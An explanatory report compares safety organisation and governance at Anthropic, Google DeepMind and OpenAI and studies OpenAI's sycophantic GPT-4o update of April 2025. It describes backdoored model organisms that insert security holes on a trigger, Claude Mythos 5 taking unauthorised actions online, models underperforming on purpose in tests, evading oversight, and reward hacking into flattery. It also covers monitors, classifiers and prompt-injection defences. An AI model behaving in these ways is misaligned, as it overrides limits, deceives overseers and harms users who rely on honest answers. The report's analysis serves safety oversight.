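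In May Anthropic moved the first deadline for the secure environment from 15 May to 30 September, to free people for a general hardening of its systems that is due by July 2027. Staff already doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. They spent most of their effort measuring how much the extra security would slow people down. The other prototype checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which would help expose an intruder who had altered the model. While building it, Anthropic began signing all the text its models produce internally, and this has caught one harmless fault.

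On alignment, Anthropic kept its Constitution (a public document about the character and principles it wants Claude to have) up to date and reported an alignment assessment for every model it assessed. It stopped routinely reviewing samples of training data because the review found nothing that existing checks had missed. This is weak evidence that the data was clean, because the review aimed only to find gross inconsistencies that Claude itself could detect. Anthropic also tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. It then retired the goal while it considers which ones work best for alignment, leaving alignment as the only stream without a dated goal. The scaling policy still commits the company to systematic alignment assessments, so the work continues without a public deadline.

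### Safeguards, from usage rules to investigations

The Safeguards organisation is Anthropic's trust and safety department, and it also does a good deal of research. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards*, an undated job listing, puts "Trust & Safety" in brackets after the department's name. Its work starts with the usage policy. Its engineers influence training indirectly by collecting patterns of abuse and passing them to research teams, who use them to make the next model harder to misuse. Before and after release, staff and bounty hunters attack the safeguards to find weaknesses.

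Once customers are using a model, Safeguards looks for abuse and enforces the rules. In October 2024 Anthropic published a plan for four layers of protection against the most dangerous misuse:

- Access controls adjust the safeguards for different users, so that a vetted biologist can get help that a stranger can't.
- Fast classifiers read prompts and replies as they appear and can stop a reply halfway.
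- Slower monitors read the conversation again. A cheap model might scan everything and hand suspicious cases to a stronger one.
- A rapid-response process patches new jailbreaks and sends hard cases to people.

Engineers also build systems that act automatically against abusive customers, and dashboards for analysts to review cases by hand. Anthropic's investigators, like OpenAI's, look for patterns across many accounts, which matters for detecting spying operations like the one that used Claude Code in 2025. Anthropic wants to have a system by 1 January 2027 that investigates some cyberattacks with little or no human involvement.

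The current scaling policy keeps most of this plan, including classifiers, access controls, bounties and threat intelligence, but it covers only catastrophic risks. Fraud, harassment and most other everyday abuse fall under the usage policy, so Safeguards works under two sets of rules that define serious harm very differently.

The layers also have to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms through which contractors gave feedback on Claude. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody could find a dangerous conversation later without searching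 the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about. Contractors are easy to overlook when one team protects the product and another protects the company, because they are neither ordinary customers nor employees.

### Does work on misuse also help with misalignment?

Anthropic gave Safeguards its own research team in 2025, at first under Mrinank Sharma. The team studies resistance to jailbreaks, automated attacks on safeguards, and monitoring, for both misuse and misalignment. Anthropic said in the announcement that working closely with the staff who run the safeguards would let the researchers learn about real threats, spot early signs of misalignment, and find out quickly whether a method works in a live product. An implicit technical reason is that the same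 monitoring can serve both purposes. A monitor that catches an agent copying files it shouldn't touch is useful whether a criminal told the agent to do it or the agent did it on its own.

In 2025 the new head of Safeguards, who had just come from Google DeepMind, posted a job advertisement on the forum LessWrong titled *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*. One commenter replied that most people who could do the job could do something better, such as work on misalignment. The commenter thought misuse was the smaller danger and much closer to an easy solution. The commenter also argued that blocking misuse through Anthropic's own service would prevent only a small part of the harm, because attackers could use stolen models, other companies' products, or openly published models that were six to twelve months behind. In the commenter's view, a better filter at Anthropic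 would probably not protect other companies' customers, whereas alignment research might make several companies safer.

The head of Safeguards agreed that alignment was "super important" but disputed the last point. He wrote that Anthropic's safeguards had influenced his work at Google DeepMind, and that Anthropic planned to keep publishing its methods. Another commenter thought the best reason to work on safeguards was that the methods, and perhaps the politics, might carry over to misalignment. The commenter thought a safeguards researcher who deliberately worked on that transfer might do as much good as someone on the Alignment Science team, but still advised people worried about misalignment to join Alignment Science by default.

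The disagreement is therefore about how useful the tools built for one problem are for the other, and the answer probably differs from one tool to another. A classifier trained to recognise questions about pathogens will not detect an agent quietly weakening a safety test. The system around the classifier, which records activity, flags suspicious cases and sends them to a person, is useful for both problems, but it can also fail for both at once. In the contractor case, a monitor for misaligned behaviour that relied on the same logs would have missed the same traffic.

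### Who checks Anthropic's own arguments

Alignment Stress-Testing is a research team that also looks for flaws in Anthropic's case that its models are safe. Evan Hubinger, who led the team, described this work in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, a talk he gave soon after the company revised its scaling policy in October 2024. Other staff tested what a model could do, built the protections and wrote reports on both. Hubinger's team, the "second line of defense", then reviewed those reports before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to go ahead.

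The team's research supports the reviews. It builds "model organisms", models deliberately given a particular flaw, much as biologists breed mice with a disease. In one project the team trained models to insert security holes into code when the prompt indicated that it was the following year. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. If Anthropic develops a strong argument that a model is safe, researchers can test it by checking whether the same argument would wrongly count these flawed models as safe. If Anthropic never develops such an argument, the flawed models are evidence for pausing.

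The current policy is vaguer about this duty. Anthropic must seek "comprehensive internal feedback" on each Risk Report, the document it publishes every three to six months about the dangers of its models. The policy doesn't specify who must give that feedback, so it would allow the company to give the review to a friendlier group. In practice, the team has kept the job at least some of the time. Hubinger and Daniel Ziegler wrote the internal review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), an early trial of the format. In 2026, Anthropic gave the team the passages it had cut from the public risk report on Claude Mythos Preview.

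After the two executives decide, the policy requires them to send the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. This protects the reviewers because an objection that the executives overrule should still reach people above them.

Outsiders have also reviewed Anthropic's arguments. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues at length that the risk from misalignment is low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, notes that the previous rating was "very low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards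 and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much wider access to company data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

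### Risks that belong to two streams

The teams' work overlaps most clearly on dangerous use of models inside Anthropic. The roadmap assigns this to safeguards, but an employee who abuses a model is also an insider threat, which security normally handles. If the user is another AI agent, the problem also concerns alignment staff. Anthropic addresses this overlap with a goal outside all four streams, which it calls "eyes on everything". By 1 January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders.

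Anthropic's scaling policy recommends that when AI can automate much of AI research, developers guard even against the people with the most access, up to the chief executive. This is advice to the industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it alone. The company's current security standard doesn't cover threats from some insiders at all.

Sabotage is a security matter when someone tampers with a model, and an alignment matter when a model does the tampering, including with its successors. Both teams use many of the same tools. For example, the August report's argument about misalignment relies partly on code review, sandboxes and protection of the weights. Preventing weapons misuse involves both safeguards and security, because a thief could run a stolen model without its filters.

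Anthropic had to apply these categories to two incidents in 2026. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and run it without its cyber safeguards. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, including motivated reasoning by the model.

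Anthropic has not always assigned blame this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, repeats AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism of the company's letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. The distinction matters because a misconfiguration can be fixed by correcting a setting, while a model willing to do harm may need retraining.

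### Who decides

Neither the roadmap nor the scaling policy contains a rule for settling conflicts between streams. The Responsible Scaling Officer, whom the policy does not name, comes closest to having that role. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, ensures the policy has enough resources and interprets it in unclear cases. The officer and the chief executive make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the trust must also approve the assessment if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

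The officer has a lot of authority for someone who must also receive complaints that the company has broken the policy. Staff can instead complain to an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and complaints about the officer must go to a board member. Under the retired alignment goal, the officer could "(and usually will)" allow employees to use a new model temporarily before its alignment audit was complete. The current policy still requires Risk Reports to examine such decisions, but only after employees have used the model. The policy gives no security officer a formal role, whereas OpenAI lets its chief information security officer propose changes to its governance framework.

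Some conflicts have become public. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to show complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, so many people could challenge them. It now has to show them to at least 200 employees, and the rest receive a version with a few cuts. Anthropic said some of the material was too sensitive to share widely as the company grew. The change protected secrecy but reduced internal scrutiny. The chief executive and the officer propose such changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

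Anthropic handled a dispute over customer data less publicly. It promises many customers that it will not keep their conversations, which protects confidential information but makes it harder for Safeguards to detect misuse. Staff finished an internal report on the problem on 29 March 2026 and sent it to "leadership". In May the company began a project to change how it keeps data for certain future models. It also decided not to set a public goal, but did not say who made that decision.

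## Google DeepMind: a research laboratory's safety teams inside a larger company

Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops the Gemini models, is part of Google, which had been dealing with spam, fraud, hackers and abusive accounts for about two decades when the first Gemini model came out in 2023. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, the laboratory therefore did not have to build all four kinds of safety work from nothing. Its own researchers work on alignment and catastrophic risk, and it shares much of the remaining safety work with other parts of Google.

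### Who does what

Rohin Shah led Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team in June 2026, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026). The plan treats AI agents as possible rogue insiders, in case alignment fails. The laboratory has teams for technical safety, security, ethics and governance, according to its *Responsibility & Safety* page, which was undated and online in September 2026.

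Trust and safety is a company-wide department at Google. Its vice president, Laurie Richardson, introduced Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, on how the company governs AI. Google has a Prohibited Use Policy for customers and content policies on child safety, dangerous and sexual content, and medical information. After Google launches a consumer product, automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse.

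Two specialist teams test products for safety. The Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, in which its members improvised as malicious users would, with text, audio, images, video and agents. The Novel AI Testing team evaluates newer kinds of products, such as advanced agents and a feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's personal data. Google DeepMind's July 2026 model card, *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*, states that specialist red teams sit outside the model development team and pass "high-level findings" back to it. This arrangement probably makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass the specific tests, but it may also give them less detail about what to fix.

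The safeguards on Google's browser agent, which carries out tasks on websites inside Chrome, are an example of deployment safety. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, vetoes any action that doesn't match what the user asked for. Other controls limit the agent to data related to its task and check each page for prompt injection. The user must confirm payments, social media posts and the use of passwords. Despite its name, the critic has more to do with deployment safety than with alignment research, because it blocks bad actions without changing the model that proposes them.

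| Kind of work | Who does it | Leader, where given | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety | Google's Trust & Safety department | Laurie Richardson | February 2026 |
| Deployment safety | Content Adversarial Red Team, Novel AI Testing team and product launch reviewers | Not given | February 2026 |
| Alignment and catastrophic-risk safety | DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, among others | Rohin Shah | June 2026 |
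| Weight security | Google's shared security infrastructure; DeepMind also has a security team | Not given | April and September 2026 |

Some of this may be out of date, because a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) mentions a leadership shakeup at DeepMind before October 2026.

### How the framework separates the risks

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers only significant and severe risks from its most capable models, and leaves ordinary harms to Google's other rules. The current version, 3.1, dates from 17 April.

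The framework sorts dangers by their cause. The first category is misuse, in which people use a model for cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second combines misalignment with a model's ability to do AI research. A model that speeds up AI research could reduce society's ability to manage all the other risks. If stolen, it could also help the thief build something more dangerous.

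DeepMind's listed deployment measures against misuse are refusal training, jailbreak detection, account moderation and checks on who users are. For misalignment, it lists limits on what a model can access, monitoring, audits and alignment training. Securing model weights helps against both, because the controls that stop someone from stealing the weights also help stop a model from copying itself elsewhere.

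The main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if DeepMind did nothing about it. For each one DeepMind recommends a security level, based on a scale from the think tank RAND:

- Level 2+ applies to the weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds. It adds protection against insiders and against well-resourced groups other than states.
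- Level 3 applies once a model has helped AI progress to accelerate substantially beyond historical rates.
- Level 4 applies once a model can replace any team at Google that works on improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

DeepMind settles for security level 2+ for models that greatly assist cyberattacks, because automated defences could reduce the damage from a theft and stronger security would slow innovation. It acknowledges that states might want to steal such a model, which would seem to justify a higher level.

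DeepMind can also accept weaker security than it recommends if its security matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Similarly, its rules on misuse allow DeepMind to count a release as adding little risk if another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. Anthropic's policy requires extra approval for this argument, but DeepMind's framework does not.

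The categories also determine when safeguards must be ready. Google DeepMind requires measures against misuse only for external release, but it requires measures against misalignment for high-risk internal use as well, such as automating AI research or building Google's security systems. Continuing to develop a model requires the security measures but neither of these other sets. OpenAI, by contrast, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches its Critical threshold.

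Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) treated misalignment as an exploratory category, with no criteria for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 made misalignment a more formal part of the framework and set an earlier threshold for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this threshold when its situational awareness and ability to evade basic oversight are strong enough that DeepMind "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. DeepMind must then reassess the risk periodically, including the risk from its own employees' use of the model.

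In the framework, DeepMind is less concerned about employees who misuse a model themselves, judging that background checks and access restrictions are enough at its current misuse thresholds. Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal reflects more concern about such insiders.

### Who approves a release

Google has several bodies with similar names, but it describes only one, DeepMind's Launch Review forum, as approving models. Products built on those models go through separate reviews, some by central risk experts and some by forums for particular applications. A new Gemini model can therefore pass its own review and still need further approval before it appears in a product such as Chrome.

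The other bodies mainly give advice. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its vice president for responsibility, Helen King, evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, works with that council on extreme risks from future systems. Both descriptions come from the undated page. Higher up, the AGI Futures Council brings together senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company, to make recommendations on long-term opportunities and risks. Google does not describe it as having the power to delay a launch, which OpenAI's board committee has.

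Under the framework, a model that has reached a threshold may go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework doesn't name this body, which is most likely the Launch Review forum. Its one-paragraph section on governance describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, but doesn't identify who carries them out.

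The framework does not disclose who makes the final decision, who can overrule it, or how a safety researcher who disagrees can appeal. It also does not assign its safeguards to particular teams. The progress report names the forum, but its description of the forum's role does not include the members or voting rules. These documents reveal less about decision rights than those from OpenAI and Anthropic, which at least name the committee or office that decides.

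*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside critique, welcomes the new thresholds and the stricter security standard but calls the governance section "thin". It also objects that the framework relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Google did involve outsiders in testing Gemini 3, giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access and obtaining assessments from Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. But the objection still holds, because these testers contribute evidence and the framework gives them no say in the decision.

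### Gemini 4 Argon, from testing to release

Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. At first it gave only a limited group access to the model, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

Under the framework, staff should test how close the model is to each threshold before such a release, giving it the tools and computing power that a determined user might add. If it has reached a critical level, they must also write a safety case. The governance function then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Small, low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, may go ahead without the full assessment if the governance function agrees.

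Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) largely follows the framework's division. Its section on misuse covers weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, with threat models, threshold assessments and independent outside testing for each. A separate section reports tests of the safeguards' coverage and resistance to jailbreaks. Google's release process therefore now includes Qi and colleagues' distinction between teaching a model to refuse and protecting that refusal from attack. The report also covers trust and safety work, in the form of monitoring and account enforcement after launch, and a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program.

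The categories overlap even within the report. Its weapons assessment covers whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. That is an alignment question, but the people assessing misuse need the answer because their results would be unreliable if the model hid its abilities.

The report groups AI research and alignment under "loss of control". It found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, though models are automating some parts of the work with people still involved. A substantial acceleration would call for level 3 protection of the weights, so the finding matters for security as well as alignment.

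The same part of the report includes an alignment assessment covering specification gaming (also called reward hacking), cheating and overreach. Under the framework, such evidence can affect how Google's own staff use a model. Once a model reaches the stealth threshold, DeepMind must add safeguards if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable. The framework's example is monitoring the reasoning the model writes out as it works.

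DeepMind repeats the full assessment for a later Gemini model only if the model has gained enough capability to undermine the earlier conclusion. On 26 August 2026, it relied on its assessments of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash to clear three translation and transcription models (Google DeepMind, 2026). This is sensible for a transcription tool, but it makes the first assessment of each generation more important, because any error in it can carry over to later models.

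Google soon used staged access again. On 29 October it gave a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to cyber defenders first (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*).

### What the laboratory gains and risks

Google's documents provide direct evidence that DeepMind's security benefits from being part of a large company. DeepMind protects its models with infrastructure that Google already maintains and tests for weaknesses. The measures it lists for level 2+ include dedicated insider-risk teams, simulated attacks by well-resourced groups and round-the-clock incident response. DeepMind can probably reach this standard faster and more cheaply than a young company could. Anthropic, by comparison, had to move staff from another security goal to harden its systems. Google's security is still not complete, and an engineer managed to steal AI trade secrets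 from the company.

The benefit of experienced moderators is also an inference, though a fairly safe one, because a department that has handled child-safety cases for years already has categories, reviewer training and enforcement procedures when the company releases a chatbot.

Google reviews the application separately after reviewing the model, and this second review may be the most valuable part of the arrangement. It partly addresses Khlaaf's point that safety depends on where a system is used. It also gives deployment safety a clearer place than it has in Anthropic's four streams, but only for Google's own applications. If the hospital built its scheduling agent on Gemini, it would presumably have to do its own review.

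The same two-stage process probably makes approval slower and responsibility harder to assign. If a malicious web page got past the Chrome agent's defences, the model's reviewers could blame the product, because the browser should have limited what the agent could do, while the product's reviewers could blame the model for obeying the page. Google's published rules don't specify who would have to act. Reuters reported months of delays before Argon's release but did not attribute them to slow safety reviews.

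A large company also uses several definitions of harm at once. The framework covers models that could contribute to significant or severe harm, content policies cover replies that fall into forbidden categories, and Google's bug bounty rules separately distinguish safety from security. Some harms could fall outside all of these definitions. The framework's manipulation threshold, which DeepMind still calls exploratory, applies to models that change people's beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm in high-stakes settings. Google tests for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and reported an improvement with Gemini 3. But the framework has no threshold for it, and a chatbot that flattered millions of people slightly too much might not break any content rule either.

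## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy. The update had passed OpenAI's launch review, although some staff who tried it beforehand thought something was wrong.

OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025 and a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, three days later. A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), added an account from inside the company, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

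GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, and users complained at once. When one asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". More seriously, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI. Late on Sunday, staff tried to reduce this behaviour by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

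The rollback only partly fixed the problem. Staff called the withdrawn version HH and the March version that replaced it GG. OpenAI told users that they now had a more balanced model, but Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company didn't go back to an earlier version because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

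### How the training went wrong

OpenAI first trains a chatbot to imitate good example answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each answer and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether the answer is correct and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. The chatbot's resulting behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

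The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each had looked beneficial on its own. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It had no evidence that memory makes sycophancy worse in general.

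Some invented numbers show how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose a user presents a bad business plan. The primary signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while user feedback scores them at 0.4 and 0.9. If feedback makes up a share *w* of the total, the honest reply scores 0.8 − 0.4*w* and the flattering reply 0.5 + 0.4*w*. The honest reply scores higher until *w* reaches 0.375. If feedback's share starts at 10% and two changes would each add 15 percentage points, either change alone raises it to 25%, and the honest reply still scores higher. Both together raise it to 40%, so training starts to favour flattery.

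### What the launch review measured

OpenAI described the checks that a new version went through, and most of the results are in its account or the one by Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Test sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testers | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it feels (a "vibe check") | Some thought it felt "slightly off" |
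| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users; also answers on suicide and health | Among the best of many candidate versions |
| Frontier-risk tests and red teaming | Severe harms such as bioweapons and cyberattacks; attempts to make the model misbehave | Not disclosed; OpenAI reserves these for frontier models and risky new products |
| A/B test | A small share of users get the new version, and staff compare ratings, preferences and usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |

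The safety evaluations could block a launch, and they covered risks such as malicious use and questions about suicide. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but mainly to track progress. A model could therefore pass every blocking test and still flatter ordinary customers, for example by praising a business plan too much.

OpenAI's launch tests did not measure sycophancy, even though its Model Spec discouraged it. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on chatbots that mirror their users, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. The company was still developing evaluations for sycophancy. Anthropic had built one in 2022, so such evaluations were feasible, and OpenAI had probably given them a low priority.

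The A/B test had a deeper flaw. It judged the new version partly by thumbs-up ratings, which were also the new training signal. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would have been just as misleading because OpenAI had trained the model to win that approval.

The two accounts differ on how plainly the testers warned the company. OpenAI wrote that nobody "explicitly flagged" sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off, being too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion stayed in Slack and never reached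 the formal review, which would be a failure to escalate. If the people who approved the launch had read the channel, OpenAI's version understates the warning.

OpenAI saw the decision as whether to withhold an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". The company launched the update and later said this was "the wrong call". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but OpenAI has not disclosed who gave the final approval.

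The software developer Willison (2025) argues in *2nd May 2025* that the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the vibe checks. That is easier to see in hindsight. "Slightly off" is a weak reason to delay months of work, and OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers have similar doubts about versions that turn out fine. If they object to half of all versions, overruling them is usually right. But the complaint that Model Behavior described was specific enough to check. Someone could have given HH a few dozen terrible ideas and counted how many it praised.

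### An owner without a veto

Alignment researchers knew this fault well. One had warned in 2021 of "sycophant models" that pursue human approval above all else, and the April failure is a clear case of reward hacking. At OpenAI, though, it came up as a question about the product's personality, far removed from the severe harms that Preparedness dealt with. The investigators who watched for abuse after launch were unlikely to find the problem either, because they were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

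The update put ordinary customers at risk while they were using ChatGPT as intended, which makes this a deployment-safety failure. The problem fell most naturally to Safety Systems, the team for released models, but the tests that could block a release concentrated on malicious users. Model Behavior came closest to being responsible for the problem, but it could only advise. OpenAI more or less conceded this when it wrote that its review of general behaviour was "less robust and formalized" than its review of the safety risks it already tracked.

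OpenAI also based the depth of its review on how much more a model could do, but the danger here came from the number of people using it. Staff expected the update to be "fairly subtle", but 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a small change in its manner could affect many of them. OpenAI concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch".

### Emotional reliance becomes a safety category

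In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a rough measurement or a tester's judgement. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give testers' opinions more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and publish the known limitations of smaller updates. In its earlier post, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose among several personalities.

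The best-documented follow-up concerns emotional reliance, a related danger OpenAI had known about for years. In 2020 its staff argued over Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to provide artificial friends, after users became dependent on them. Some employees thought this was too risky, while others thought adults should be free to choose. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI addressed part of the problem through its usage rules by banning developers from using its tools for "adult content". Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

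By 2024 researchers were studying emotional reliance. The safety document for GPT-4o listed it as a risk, according to *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o's emotional impact* (2024). That autumn OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The new humanlike voice made no difference, though the researchers had suspected it would. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

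OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) added emotional reliance to the company's standard safety tests on 27 October 2025. OpenAI was looking for exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that autumn, so this would be about 1.2 million people, though OpenAI warned that small differences in method can greatly change figures for such rare events.

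In the same document, OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, cut undesirable answers about emotional reliance by about 80% in real traffic. On a set of difficult conversations, automated graders scored the new version at 97%, up from 50% for the previous GPT-5. Clinicians who compared it with the older GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesirable answers. The clinicians' assessment was clearly less favorable than the automated one, though the figures can't be compared directly because they come from different conversations and starting points. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

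OpenAI kept the new category. In November 2025 it included emotional reliance in its safety review before launching GPT-5.1, and Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release* reported better scores for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a separate emotional-reliance test for users under 18. For users of any age, the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships".

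But the test examines what the model writes. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes it as a check for content that the company's policies on unhealthy attachment forbid. A chatbot could pass on every reply and still take up most of someone's evenings, and the 2024 study linked heavy use to bad outcomes. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o but unable to spot harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable. A reliance test also would not have caught everything wrong with HH, because a model can praise a terrible plan without anyone growing attached to the model.

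The commercial pressure also remained. The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement" and treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, which they often are. But return visits were also among the metrics that had made HH look like the best candidate in April.

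Better scores don't prove that OpenAI would stop a launch over a bad one. By September 2026 it required its Astra models to pass some alignment tests before it made them widely available to employees as coding agents. It introduced this requirement because of those models' hacking abilities, so the requirement is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat another flattering chatbot.

### The lawsuits

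In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. He had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, before HH existed. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had encouraged him to seek help, but acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. A California court order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the Raine suit among those that lawyers wanted the courts to handle together. By 1 December 2026 the coordinated group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

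In a federal suit concerning the period after the rollback, the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself in August 2025 alleges that GPT-4o's sycophancy reinforced his paranoia over hundreds of hours of conversation. The court declined to halt the case in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*.

OpenAI's candour in 2025 has also become evidence against it. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes the company's first post, which said GPT-4o's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", and treats this as an admission. The complaint also alleges that Altman overruled the safety team before GPT-4o's original launch in 2024 and that OpenAI compressed months of testing into a week. Lawyers may well advise the company to be vaguer next time, and outsiders would then learn less about why a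 review failed.

State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more states on 14 October. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to build dependency.

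The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, is the most relevant to the newer safeguards. His family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death, and did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when he brought up suicide in March 2026. He died in April, about six months after OpenAI made testing for emotional reliance standard. If the allegations are true, serious failures continued after that testing began.

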